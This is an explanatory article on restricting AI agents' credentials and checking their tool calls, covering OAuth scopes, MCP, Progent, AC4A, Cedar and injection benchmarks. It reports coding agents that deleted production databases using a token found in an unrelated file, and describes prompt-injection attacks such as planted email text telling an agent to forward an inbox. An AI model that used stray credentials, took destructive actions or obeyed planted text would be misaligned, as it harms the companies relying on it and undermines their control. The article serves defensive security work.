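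Abdelwahab wrote that the same thing could not happen again. That is true of that API call, but the delay doesn't cover every way to destroy the data. In May, muckenhammer-create (2026) reported in *Production Data Loss* that they had accidentally replaced a database volume. They were told that a deleted volume would be recoverable for 48 hours, but a wiped one would not. As of December 2026, Railway's *Backups* still states that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. An agent with the database password could also delete the records without deleting the volume, so the delay would never start.

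### Which safeguards would have worked

The table takes each link in the chain and shows which of four safeguards could have broken it.

| Link in the chain | Better training | Narrower token | Deletion delay | Separate backups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to fix an error by deleting a volume | Possibly | No | No | No |
| It looks for a token and uses one from an unrelated file | Possibly | No | No | No |
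| The token permits deletion of production data | No | Yes, if it excludes production or deletion | No | No |
| The deletion is final at once | No | No | Yes, for 48 hours | No |
| The recent backups disappear too | No | No | Yes, if it covers backups | Yes |

Better training might have stopped the chain earliest, but Crane was already using Anthropic's flagship model at the time, with safety rules in its instructions. One rule that the agent quoted afterwards banned destructive "git" commands, which act on a code repository. The rule didn't literally cover a request to a hosting company, so the model had to infer that the same caution applied.

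Newer models still make this kind of mistake. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reported in July that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production environment for a test one and destroyed a database, and that backups saved only part of the data. A year earlier, Fortune (2025) described a coding agent from Replit that wiped live records on more than 1,200 executives during a freeze meant to prevent changes. We can't tell from such cases how often agents do this, and training may well have made it rarer.

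A narrower token would have protected the database whatever the model did, but only if it couldn't delete the production volume. A project token for staging would have met that condition, but the token was meant for managing domains. If those domains belonged to the live service, the closest fit among Railway's tokens would have been a project token for production. In September, 0xsikipon noted in *Project Token Can’t Rename Volumes* that project tokens can delete volumes. If that was already true in April, Crane could have chosen the narrowest token available and still lost the database. Only a token limited to domain operations would have been safe to leave in that file, and Railway didn't offer one.

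The 48-hour deletion delay would have made this call harmless, because Crane noticed the loss and contacted Railway within 10 minutes. A company that found out after a long weekend might be too late to stop the deletion.

A separate nightly backup would have reduced the gap in the records from three months to a day at most, though it would not have prevented the deletion or the interruption. The backup has to be somewhere the agent's credentials can't reach. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* explains that only a copy exported off the volume survives the volume's deletion, and suggests storing it in a separate Railway storage bucket or with another provider. With an unsecured account token on the machine, another provider is safer, since that token can be used to do anything its owner can do to any resource in the account. PocketOS was lucky that Railway had a copy of its own. Tom's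 Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes another case, in which an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a finished season, and the show couldn't air.

The easiest fix, which the table omits, would have been for Crane to remove the token from the machine, so that the agent had no token to find. Crane wrote that PocketOS would never have stored the token there if it had known what the token could do. Steps 3 and 4 of the inventory are for finding out what a token can do.

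### How common excess access is

Many companies probably have tokens like Crane's. Atwell (2026), in *1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance*, reports a survey of 1,000 employees, half developers and half in IT or security, at American firms with at least 250 staff. By their account, agents reach unapproved data at 41% of organisations, and agents' access is roughly double what the companies permit across the categories of data in the survey. 40% of the developers said they give agents access that continues after the task ends.

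1Password has a commercial interest in these results. It sells tools for managing passwords and other credentials, and in the week it published the survey, it launched a product that grants access for one task and then removes it. Mitchell's (2026) article on the launch, *1Password launches privileged access tools for AI agents*, cites the 40% figure.

The main result is also less precise than it looks. The survey compared what agents are allowed to access with what they can access in practice, so the 41% may include data that an agent could have opened but never did. Respondents reported their impressions, and Atwell admits that nobody can offer more than a "best guess" about what agents reach. A third of the IT and security staff surveyed had no idea how many agents and other automated accounts their company used.

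The answers about people's own habits are more trustworthy. Respondents could name several places where they keep secrets such as tokens. Environment files (which hold a program's settings) were named by 30%, while 25% said they write secrets directly into code, scripts or configuration files, and 23% said they share them with colleagues by email or chat. An agent that can read these places can use the secrets in them. Email is the most worrying of the three for the travel assistant, because reading mail is part of its job.

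### The travel assistant's inventory

This invented inventory lists what the assistant might be able to reach if the company set it up in a hurry. The last column shows what it needs to book trips.

| Access | Where it comes from | What it permits | Can someone undo it? | What shares the resource | Needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail token | Given | Read, send and delete all of an employee's mail | Deleting, for a few weeks; sending, no | Private letters, password resets | Reading travel mail only |
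| Calendar token | Given | Read and change every event | Yes, by hand, if someone notices | Colleagues' meetings | Reading only |
| Search key | Given | Search flights and hotels | Nothing to undo | The company's search quota | Yes |
| Booking login | Given | Book, change or cancel any employee's trip | Until the refund deadline, if the fare allows | Colleagues' reservations | Only for the employee who asked |
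| Company card | Given | Pay any seller up to the card's limit | Sometimes, by refund or dispute | Other departments' budgets | Only for approved bookings |
| Browser session | Inherited | Use any site where the employee is signed in | Varies by site | Expenses, personnel records | **No** |
| Shared drive | Inherited | Read and edit the employee's files | Edits, from older versions; leaks, no | Contracts, salary lists | **No** |
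| Finance login | Found in a configuration file | Pay suppliers by bank transfer | Rarely | Payroll | **No** |
| Developer's cloud token | Found in a setup script | Delete the assistant's server and database | Only from a copy held elsewhere | Logs and backups | **No** |
| Password-reset emails | Found in the mailbox | Take over accounts that reset by email | With difficulty | Every account tied to that address | **No** |

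Only the search key is right as it stands. Four entries are too broad, and the assistant doesn't need the other five. Those five can still account for most of the risk. Suppose the assistant misuses the finance login in one task out of 100,000 and each misuse costs $200,000. At 2,000 tasks a month, the expected loss is $4,000 a month, nearly seven times the $600 lost to one wasted booking a month. The company would almost certainly miss such a rare fault in testing, but it can delete the login from the configuration file in a minute.

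The reset emails are harder to remove because they arrive in the same mailbox as the hotel confirmations, and a read-only mail token would still expose them. The company could forward only travel messages to a separate mailbox and give the assistant access only to that mailbox. The company should also repeat the search in step 3 whenever someone changes the assistant's server or adds a tool, because a new script can put a forgotten token back within reach.

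## Giving the agent its own narrow, short-lived credentials

Once the company removes the five entries the travel assistant doesn't need, four remain that are too broad: the mail token, the calendar token, the booking login and the company card. Before replacing them, the company has to decide whose identity the assistant uses when it calls each service.

### Whose identity the agent uses

| | The employee's login | An account of its own | Its own identity, on the employee's behalf |
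|---|---|---|---|
| What the assistant can reach | Everything that employee can reach | Everything it might need for any employee | Only what both the employee and the assistant may do |
| What the service's log shows | The employee acted | The assistant acted | The assistant acted for that employee |
| Confused deputy risk | An outsider's text can exploit all of the employee's access | An employee can also use the assistant to change a colleague's trip | An outsider's text can exploit only the shared part |

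The right-hand column is the best choice for booking trips. Giving the agent its own account is reasonable for work that nobody in particular requested, such as a nightly check of fares. The right-hand option narrows the agent's access only if the service, or whoever issues the token, checks the rights of both the employee and the agent. If the employee may fly business class but the agent may book only economy, a service that checks only the employee's rights will let the agent book business class.

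Microsoft's guidance warns that many teams discover during an incident that their logs show which tool the agent called but not who authorised the call. It recommends giving each agent its own identity, with a named owner, and granting extra rights only for as long as a particular job lasts. Logs should record the agent, the role and scope it used, the user it acted for, and an identifier that links the steps of one task. In Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*, Michael Scott, security chief at the data company Immuta, argues that an agent deserves less trust than the employee it works for, since it may find uses for a permission that nobody considered when granting it.

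### How OAuth issues a token

Most online services let outside software act for a user through OAuth. For the travel assistant, it works like this:

1. The company's application sends the employee's browser to the mail provider's authorisation server, with a list of the scopes it wants.
2. The employee signs in there and agrees to the scopes. The application never sees the password.
3. The authorisation server sends the browser back with a single-use code.
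4. The application exchanges the code for an access token, and often for a refresh token that can obtain new access tokens later.
5. The application attaches the access token to each request, and the mail service checks that its scopes cover the request.

The employee consents only once, at step 2. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts a widely used standard for agent tools, points out that the agent may still be acting on that consent hundreds of calls later, in ways the employee never expected.

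A scope also captures little of what the employee wanted. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a scope specifies a kind of action, such as making a transfer, but not the amount or the recipient. An employee who wants to send Bob $100 has to let the agent make transfers in general.

*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) outlines three OAuth extensions that narrow a token further. One of them, resource indicators, ties a token to one service, so a hotel site can't reuse it at the mail provider.

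Token exchange, published as RFC 8693 in 2020, lets an application submit a token for the employee and a token for the assistant, and receive one that names the employee as the subject and the assistant as the actor. The standard also allows impersonation, in which the new token names only the employee. The company should ask for a token that names both, because impersonation brings back the problems of the borrowed login.

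Rich authorisation requests (RFC 9396, 2023) replace a bare scope with structured details, such as a payment of a stated amount to a stated merchant. Each service defines which details it accepts. Sharma and colleagues object that the values must be known in advance. A task such as "pay a quarter of my card balance" has no fixed amount until the agent looks up the balance, so a task with many steps can require a separate approval for each call.

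Expiry and revocation limit how long a token works. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of GitHub, which lets an app obtain tokens that last one hour and cover only named code repositories. Revocation is not immediate, because services may reuse the result of an earlier check and requests already under way will finish. Some services check only a token's signature and expiry time, not whether the issuer has revoked it, so they accept a revoked token until it expires. The company should also revoke any refresh token, or the application can use it to obtain a new access token.

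### A token for one trip

Suppose an employee asks for a hotel in Berlin from 8 to 10 December 2026, for at most $600, and the booking service supports both token exchange and rich authorisation requests. The company's application could send this invented request to the service's authorisation server:

| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `grant_type` | Token exchange | Says which kind of request this is |
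| `subject_token` | Proof that employee 4417 has signed in | Names the person the assistant acts for |
| `actor_token` | Proof of the travel assistant's identity | Names the agent |
| `resource` | The booking service | Stops other services from accepting the token |
| `authorization_details` | One hotel booking; Berlin; 8–10 December; at most $600 | Limits what the token can do |

Two more fields give the types of the two submitted tokens. The standard has no field for requesting the new token's lifetime, so the authorisation server sets one, for example ten minutes, and reports it in its reply.

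An ordinary access token is a bearer token, meaning anyone who holds it can use it. A thief who copied this one could book one Berlin hotel for those nights in the employee's name, perhaps one the thief owns. The thief couldn't read mail, cancel a colleague's trip or spend more than $600. With the old booking login, the thief could change every employee's trips until somebody noticed.

The limit of one booking is essential, because if the booking service enforced only the price limit, a thief who made one booking a second could spend $360,000 in ten minutes. If the service enforces both limits, the total exposure is small. Two thousand tasks a month at ten minutes each add up to 20,000 minutes of token life. Spread over about 10,560 office minutes in a month, that averages roughly two live tokens at any moment. Someone who stole both could spend at most about $1,200.

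The company can make theft harder still by binding the token to a cryptographic key that only its application holds. This doesn't help against prompt injection, because the application would be using its own key. The two submitted tokens need more protection than the one they produce, since a thief with both could request tokens for other trips.

The values in `authorization_details` should come from something the employee confirmed, such as a form that shows the city, dates and price. If the model fills them in and nobody checks, a misled model can request a token for the attacker's hotel.

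### The Model Context Protocol

Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. The current specification, Model Context Protocol (2026), is dated 28 July 2026 and builds on OAuth 2.1, a draft revision of OAuth 2.0. The tool's server is the protected service, and the agent's application is the client. If the client calls without a token, the server rejects the call and can list the scopes (permissions) required. The client then gets a token from an authorisation server, where the user signs in if necessary. If a later call needs more access, the server returns an "insufficient_scope" error and the client requests a token with broader permissions.

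The Model Context Protocol (MCP) protects well against one kind of confused deputy. A server must reject tokens meant for other services, and it must get its own token for any further service instead of forwarding the client's. The token's scope depends more on the server's developer. MCP documentation says clients should request only the scopes they need, but if the server refuses a request without listing any scopes, the client asks for every scope the server advertises. That list is supposed to be minimal, but a careless developer can put every scope in it.

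Tokens also tend to accumulate permissions. Descope, which sells login software, explains that a client asking for more access requests its old scopes together with the new ones. The travel assistant might still have permission to change bookings while it looks up a train timetable, unless the token expires or the application starts again with a narrow one. A wider token also does not prove that a person is present. WorkOS, another vendor, notes that the request for more access concerns only what a token covers, and that MCP's specification leaves out the separate OAuth standard for checking how recently someone signed in.

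An official extension lets a company use its own sign-in system to control which clients may reach which servers for which employees, without a consent screen for each person. The company can then withdraw the travel assistant's access in one place, but a permissive central policy also applies to everyone at once.

### Handing work to another agent

The travel assistant might give the hotel search to a second agent. That agent needs the city, the dates, the price limit and the search key, but not the employee's mail or the right to book. An agent that receives work from another agent should get only the part of the sender's authority that its job requires.

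The assistant's application can request the narrower token through another token exchange, or it can use a macaroon, a token that works only when every condition attached to it is met. Anyone who holds a macaroon can add conditions but can't remove them, so the application could add "searches only" and "expires in five minutes" without contacting the issuer.

Token exchange can also record the chain of agents by nesting each earlier actor inside the current one. Under RFC 8693, services must base their decisions on the employee and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as information only, which is useful to an investigator. Whoever issues each new token therefore has to check that it grants less authority than the last.

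When several agents share a limit, the system must count their use together. If the assistant gives each of three helpers a copy of the $600 limit, they can spend $1,800 on one trip. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose counting everything that helpers do against the budget of the agent that started them, which also stops an agent from getting around its limit by starting new helpers.

Narrow tokens don't stop a helper agent from influencing the agent that called it. In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) treats any channel between two agents as two-way, because a helper's answer can carry planted instructions. The hotel search agent may not be allowed to make payments, but if it returns a hotel's text saying that a deposit is due, the assistant that reads the text can pay. Parisel therefore recommends reviewing the combined permissions of agents that can affect one another.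 The paper offers a theory and an illustration but no test on deployed agents.

### Working out the access from the task

Someone still has to choose the scopes. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, leave this to ordinary software. The agent submits a plan listing the calls it intends to make, and MiniScope looks up which scopes authorise each call. It then solves

minimise Σ c(s) × x(s), so that every planned call has at least one chosen scope that authorises it

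where x(s) is 1 if scope s is chosen and 0 otherwise, and c(s) is the number of different calls that s authorises. Suppose a plan has to list calendars and read events. If one scope for each covers 3 and 6 calls, and a single scope for both covers 12, the software picks the two small ones at a cost of 9. MiniScope asks the user to approve any scope the agent doesn't already have, keeps the real credentials away from the agent, and checks each call before forwarding it.

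Zhu and colleagues compared MiniScope with asking a language model to pick the scopes, using invented requests for ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. Leading commercial models found the smallest set of scopes 70–83% of the time, and open models 20–34%. MiniScope added 1–6% to the running time. They counted MiniScope's own answers as correct, so the comparison couldn't have revealed errors in them.

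They also found that six of the ready-made connections ChatGPT and Claude offered to other services requested more access than their advertised functions needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connection, for instance, requested scopes that covered 50 kinds of call when 32 would have been enough. The excess included permission to change and delete mail that it was only supposed to read. The problem is an old one. *Improving Google A2A Protocol* (2025) cites research that found unnecessary scopes in 18.5% of OAuth deployments on the web.

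MiniScope can't determine whether the plan itself is sound. If a planted instruction adds "delete this email" to the plan, MiniScope prompts the user for permission to delete mail, and the user has to notice that something is wrong. If the agent already has that permission, MiniScope allows the deletion.

Sometimes a task also has no single smallest set of permissions. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, generated tasks from the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. For about 30% of the Microsoft tasks and 3% of the Google ones, at least two minimal sets were sufficient, each allowing something the other didn't. To read a project's details in BigQuery, Google's data service, an agent could use either a scope that covers 286 operations, including writes, or a read-only scope that covers 565. MiniScope's formula would favour the first because it counts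 operations, but a company that mainly fears damage to its data would choose the second.

Sharma and colleagues go beyond scopes with a system called PAuth, in which the user's request itself is the authorisation. Suppose an employee asks for the cheapest hotel in Berlin on Tuesday, if it costs less than $300:

1. The employee's device signs the text of the request, so the agent can't alter it.
2. A language model at the booking service translates the request into a short program. Ordinary software turns this into a rule for the booking call: the hotel must be the cheapest one in the search results, and its price must be below $300.
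3. When the agent searches, the service returns the results with a signature that shows which call produced them.
4. When the agent tries to book, the service recalculates the answer from the signed results. If the hotel or price doesn't match, it asks the employee.

In tests on 100 tasks, PAuth allowed every task whose description was complete. With the original wording, it allowed 71 and asked the user to approve the other 29, which were too vague. It also paused all 634 calls that departed from the task, for example by changing a recipient or skipping a condition, and asked the user about them, so the outcome would depend on the user's answer.

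The 634 calls are weak evidence because the step most likely to fail, the model's translation, happens only once per task at each service. There were no failures in 100 tasks, but by the rule of three, the failure rate could still be up to 3%, and the researchers had chosen or rewritten the tasks to be clear. PAuth also requires each service to run a language model and read the employee's request, although a company could run a trusted intermediary for services that don't take part.

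### Starting low and asking for more

An agent can instead start with very little access and request more at each step. Xu's results suggest that planning ahead would add little. On 23,448 generated Google workflows, choosing scopes one step at a time produced a minimal set for the whole workflow at least 98.8% of the time.

The most detailed proposal of this kind is elastic least privilege, from Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa. The agent has a small baseline of permanent access, and its owner sets an outer limit on what it may request. Anything above the baseline is a lease that expires automatically, after at most 60 minutes for reading or 20 for writing in their example. Each lease uses part of a budget that refills slowly. Powerful access and repeated requests use more of it, so a misled agent that keeps asking soon runs out. Some combinations are forbidden however much of the budget is left,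 such as text from strangers together with private data and a way to send it out. The travel assistant's ordinary work involves all three, so it would need an exception or a different design.

In a worked example, a coding agent that requested write access only when it was ready to write held it for 6 minutes instead of 20 and used 93 units of its budget instead of 240. In a simulated attack, a misled agent could keep access to eight private repositories for 11 to 18 minutes each before its budget ran out. A rule against combining certain permissions prevented it from publishing them, but even a few minutes is enough to copy a repository. These numbers were chosen for illustration and don't come from an experiment.

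Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested one part of this idea in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* They labelled each tool in the 544 ToolPrivBench scenarios with its level of access and a cost from 1 to 10. Nothing enforced the labels. With them, Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, used a powerful tool before trying all the modest ones in 19.1% of scenarios, down from 38.4%. Labels about response times, which had nothing to do with privilege, didn't reduce that rate for any of the eight models.

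Most of that improvement was only a delay in using powerful tools. Qwen3.5-397B still used one at some point in 73.0% of scenarios, down from 77.2%. When the researchers also instructed it to prefer low privilege and retry failed tools, the figure fell to 39.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used powerful tools in any version of the test, but without labels or instructions it finished only 19.9% of tasks, because it usually stopped and reported the failures. Labels are easy to add and worth adding, but an agent that uses a powerful tool in 39% of scenarios needs a lease or a limit that it can't ignore.

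### What outside services offer

All these methods are limited by what the outside service will accept. A customer can request only the scopes that a service has defined, and many are broad. One Microsoft permission for managing devices covers 2,177 operations, by Xu's count. Zhu and colleagues counted 5 scopes for 81 kinds of call in Google's storage service, and 84 scopes for 247 kinds in Slack. The PocketOS token could delete a database because Railway offered no token limited to managing domains.

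Even a service with many scopes may not have one that fits the task. Gmail's read-only scope covers the whole mailbox, and no scope covers only messages about travel.

Where a service has no suitable scope, the company can put its own gateway software between the assistant and the service. The gateway keeps the service's broad credential, gives the assistant a narrow token, and forwards only the requests that the token allows. The broad credential still exists, so a fault in the gateway can expose everything that credential covers. The company can also split the data, as with the separate mailbox for travel messages.

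For the travel assistant, the replacements might look like this:

| Old credential | Replacement | What a misled assistant could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Full mail token | Read-only token for a mailbox that receives only travel messages | Reveal travel plans, if it has a way to send them out |
| Full calendar token | Read-only token for events | Reveal the employee's meetings in the same way |
| Booking login for all employees | Ten-minute token for one approved trip, issued by a gateway | Book a bad hotel within the approved dates and price |
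| Company card | A payment credential limited to the approved purchase | Pay for that bad hotel |

A booking service that offers only one login for the whole company would make the third row depend entirely on the gateway's own checks.

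## Checking each action against written rules

A gateway that holds a broad booking login has to decide which of the assistant's requests to forward. The scope for managing bookings isn't enough to decide this, because it covers a $200 room and a $2,000 suite, the employee's own trip and a colleague's. A policy check examines each call separately, so it can distinguish between these requests.

### How a check decides

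The check looks at the tool's name, the arguments the model filled in, and some context that the model doesn't control, such as which employee has signed in. A rule engine, which is an ordinary program, compares these with a list of rules and allows or blocks the call. These invented rules would cover the travel assistant's hotel bookings:

```
BLOCK any call that no ALLOW rule matches.
A FORBID rule overrides every ALLOW rule.

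1. ALLOW  search_hotels
2. ALLOW  read_mail       IF mailbox = employee.travel_mailbox
3. ALLOW  book_hotel      IF offer.city = trip.city
                          AND offer.dates = trip.dates
                          AND offer.total <= trip.limit
4. ALLOW  cancel_booking  IF booking.traveller = employee
5. FORBID book_hotel      IF offer.seller is not in approved_suppliers
```

The value of `employee` comes from the sign-in, and `trip` comes from the form on which the employee confirmed a hotel in Berlin from 8 to 10 December for at most $600. The model supplies only the number of an offer or booking, and the gateway looks up the rest at the booking service. Here is what happens to three calls:

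| Call | What the gateway finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `book_hotel(offer 81)` | Berlin, 8–10 December, $540, approved chain | Allowed by rule 3 |
| `cancel_booking(booking 302)` | A colleague's room at a conference hotel that is now full | Blocked, because no rule allows it |
| `book_hotel(offer 97)` | Schönefeld, 8–10 December, $410, approved chain | **Wrongly blocked**, because the city isn't Berlin |

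The second call is the kind an overeager assistant might make to free a room. Nobody had to foresee it, since the engine blocks whatever the rules don't allow. The third call reveals a mistake in the rules. Berlin's airport is in Schönefeld, just outside the city, and an employee with an early flight might well want to sleep there. The company could replace the city's name with a maximum distance, but only after someone notices the problem.

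The source of each value a rule checks matters as much as the rule itself. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, from Amazon's cloud computing business AWS, describes a shop that offers bulk discounts to platinum customers who order at least 50 items. The customer's tier comes from a login token, so the model can't invent it, but the quantity comes from the model. Checking a number from the model works if the service will act on that same number, as with the amount of a refund, but not if the number only describes something. For example, if the assistant could state the room's price itself, it could be misled into reporting $540 for a $900 room and pass rule 3.

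### Where the check has to sit

AWS puts the check in a gateway between the agent and its tools because the company can't trust the model's plan. Checks inside each tool would also be outside the model, but they become hard to review as the number of tools grows. The gateway can also hide from the model any tool that the rules would always block.

A gateway checks only the traffic that passes through it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that agents act through command lines, programming interfaces and screens, and that a rule about an operation works only if every way of performing it is checked. In *ceLLMate*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) considered blocking a browser agent's navigation tool to stop it from opening the site Hacker News, but in their preliminary experiments the agent could still get there by searching on DuckDuckGo and clicking the result.

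The travel company should therefore keep the booking credential only in the gateway and stop the assistant's server from contacting the booking service directly. Default denial has to cover every tool, including those nobody expects the assistant to use. Yang and colleagues found that agents moved to more powerful tools after less powerful ones failed, and an agent may respond to a blocked call in the same way.

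Tools that run commands are harder to check. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) contrasts a check before the call, which is applied to the command's text, with a sandbox, which acts when the running command tries to access a file or network. A short command can start a program that does almost anything, so rules about its text give weak protection.

### Progent: rules that change with the task

The rules above suit an agent with one narrow job. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, built a system for agents whose tasks vary too much for one fixed list. A Progent rule has four parts:

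- an effect, which is either allow or forbid
- the name of a tool
- conditions on the tool's arguments, such as a maximum amount, a list of permitted recipients or a text pattern
- a fallback for blocked calls, which can end the task, ask the user, or send the agent an explanation so that it can try something else

Forbid rules come first, and Progent blocks any call that no rule matches. A person writes the fixed rules, which apply to every task. A language model drafts the others from the user's request and updates them as the task goes on. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a certain email:

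1. The drafting model sees only the request and the list of tools. It allows one thing, a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's account on Slack, a chat service. The model proposes to allow three more tools. This widens the agent's permissions, so it needs approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The model narrows the Slack rule to that name, and the change takes effect automatically.
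4. One of the recent emails contains planted text telling the agent to forward the inbox to an attacker. If this fools the drafting model too, it will propose to allow sending mail, which again needs approval. If the approver refuses, Progent blocks the attempt and the agent finishes the summary.

No language model decides whether a change is a widening. If A(P) is the set of calls that the rules P allow, new rules P′ count as a narrowing when

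A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A solver, a program that tests logical formulas, checks whether the new rules allow any call that the old ones block. If they do, the change needs approval. Planted text can therefore influence what the model proposes, but it can't widen the agent's permissions unless the approver agrees.

Progent applies the fixed rules first and uses a drafted rule only if no fixed rule matches the call. If no fixed rule mentions bank transfers, a drafted rule can therefore allow them. Shi and colleagues write that drafted rules can never allow more than the fixed ones do, but under the procedure they define, this is true only of calls that a fixed rule forbids. A company that wants a limit to hold in every task has to write it as a fixed rule that forbids the call. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* describes a stricter arrangement for cloud accounts,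 in which a separate ceiling on an agent's permissions applies even if someone changes its other rules.

### How well Progent worked

With GPT-4o as both the agent and the drafting model, Shi and colleagues measured how often attacks succeeded on AgentDojo:

| Setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| Rules drafted once, then left alone | 2.5% |
| Rules updated, every widening approved automatically | 1.0% |
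| A careful person reviews the first rules and every widening | 0% |

Most of the benefit came from the first draft of the rules, which the model wrote before it had read anything from a stranger. The agent completed about as many of its ordinary tasks as before. Only 6% of updates widened the rules, so a person approving those updates would have had little to do. On a second benchmark, ASB, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, and most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools with names and descriptions that closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

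The attacks in the table were AgentDojo's fixed texts, which current models mostly resist without added defenses. Shi and colleagues also tried three attacks aimed at the drafting model, one of which adapted automatically, and found that they raised the attack success rate only marginally. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, Progent cut the attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5%. This gives a q of about 0.07 in the expected loss formula, compared with 0.03 for GPT-4o. The better-trained model and the rules each stopped attacks that the other would have let through.

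The Progent paper leaves out two AgentDojo attacks that matter a great deal to a travel company. In both, the attacker persuades the agent to choose a different, legitimate hotel. Progent can't block this, because the user asked the agent to book a hotel.

### AC4A and Cedar

Progent attaches its conditions to particular tools, so if two tools can read the calendar, someone has to restrict both. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches permissions to the data instead. Each permission pairs a resource with an action, for example "June 2026 in the calendar" with "read". When the agent makes a call, a function supplied by the application's developer works out which permissions the call needs. AC4A allows the call only if the permissions the user has granted cover all of them.

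They demonstrated it on a flight booking that involved Outlook's calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet. With permission to read June's calendar entries, the agent could find free days that month but couldn't read July's entries or add an event on 29 June. It could search for flights but needed separate permissions to book flight DL 1847 and to read the credit card.

AC4A applies the same permissions to web pages. A configuration file links parts of a page to resources, and AC4A hides the forbidden parts before the agent sees them. Parts the file doesn't mention stay visible, so AC4A doesn't deny by default on web pages. If Outlook changes its layout and the file no longer matches, the agent may see entries it shouldn't. AC4A also can't yet compare amounts. To allow only purchases under $200, a developer has to define them as a separate resource. The paper shows that the permissions work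 as designed in these cases, but it didn't measure how many attacks they stop or how many tasks they disrupt.

Companies can also write rules in a general rule language such as Cedar, which AWS developed and released as open source. A Cedar rule has an effect, a scope (who may do what, and where) and conditions. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example that lets a user named John process refunds below $500. As in the travel assistant's rules, Cedar blocks any action that no rule permits, and a forbid rule always overrides a permit rule, so the order of the rules doesn't matter.

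Cedar has no loops and stores nothing between decisions, so a limit of one booking per trip needs a counter outside the rules. These restrictions let software analyse Cedar rules mathematically and report what a change will do. In an example from AWS, a rule allows discounts on orders of at least 50 items unless the order includes limited-edition products. Someone changes the exception to "limited-edition products and more than 200 items". This narrows the exception, so an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount. Many reviewers would think the added condition makes the rule stricter, but Cedar's analysis reports that the new rule is more permissive.

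### Comparing rules with prompts and judges

*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) compares a policy check with other defences against the same attacks. In each scenario, a simulated agent that maintains a computer network reads a support ticket, log or chat message and chooses one tool. The most dangerous tool changes the network's configuration. In 80 of the 130 scenarios, the text contains an attack, such as a fake approval from a manager. In 10 others, a configuration change is legitimate and a trusted record confirms it. The study tests each defence with three models, which gives 240 runs with an attack and 30 with a legitimate change.

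| Defence | Attacked runs that ended in an unsafe action | Approved changes carried out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 100% |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 25.6% | 100% |
| The same, repeated after the outside text | 21.7% | Not tested |
| Marks around the outside text | 18.3% | Not tested |
| The model judges its own proposal in a second pass | 10.0% | Not tested |
| Fixed list that blocks configuration changes | 5.0% | 0% |
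| Policy gate that checks the approval record | 0% | 100% |

The policy gate allows a configuration change only if the trusted record shows approval for that tool, device and change, with a request number and a current maintenance window. None of the attacks came with such a record, so the gate was bound to block every unapproved change. Shayoni and colleagues calculate an upper limit of 1.58% for its failure rate, but that figure means little because the result follows from the rule rather than from chance. An attacker who could alter the approval records would get through. The results for approved changes are better evidence, because they show that the gate didn't simply block everything.

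The fixed list blocked every action of one kind, which made it useless for legitimate changes. The paper calls it an allowlist, but it was a blocklist that named one forbidden tool and permitted the rest. All 12 of its failures came from an unlisted tool that reveals the network's layout. Denying every tool not explicitly permitted would have prevented them.

The models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the scores for prompts and judges varied widely between them. With marks around the outside text, Llama 3.1 took an unsafe action in 1.25% of attacked runs and Qwen 2.5 in 48.75%. The leading models of late 2026 would probably do much better, so the gate's advantage would be smaller than the table shows for a company that uses one of them. The gate's own result should carry over to other models, since its check on configuration changes depends on the approval record, not the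 model's judgment.

### Who writes the rules

A rule engine gives the same answer every time, but *ToolGuardian* (2026) points out that a wrong rule or a missing exception will still produce a wrong decision. Few companies have staff who are fluent in rule languages, so language models increasingly write the rules. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) advertises a feature that automatically converts ordinary English into Cedar.

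Models make serious mistakes at this. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, gave a model 372 access requirements in English to translate into Rego, another widely used rule language. From a single prompt, 15.3% of the results were correct. When software split each requirement into parts, limited the model to the organisation's own vocabulary, and tested and repaired the output, the figure rose to 50.3%. The standard was strict, since a rule also failed if it broke the conventions of a style checker. But many errors concerned the meaning:

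- In 62.5% of the requirements that prohibited something, the single-prompt version lacked a working prohibition. Default denial hides this mistake until some other rule allows the action.
- In 60% of the requirements that depended on ownership, it dropped the condition. For the travel assistant, this would turn "employees may cancel their own bookings" into "employees may cancel bookings".
- It sometimes replaced a person with a role, so that "the assigned nurse" became any nurse.

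Automatic checks catch only some of these errors. *Reparo* (2026) has models write access rules for existing software. A checking program accepted 99–100% of the rules after guiding their repair, but a rule it accepts can still be wrong. Cedar's analysis goes further and can find rules that allow everything or nothing. For example, a rule that requires a customer to be both gold and platinum allows nothing. The analysis can't detect that a company wrote $6,000 when it meant $600.

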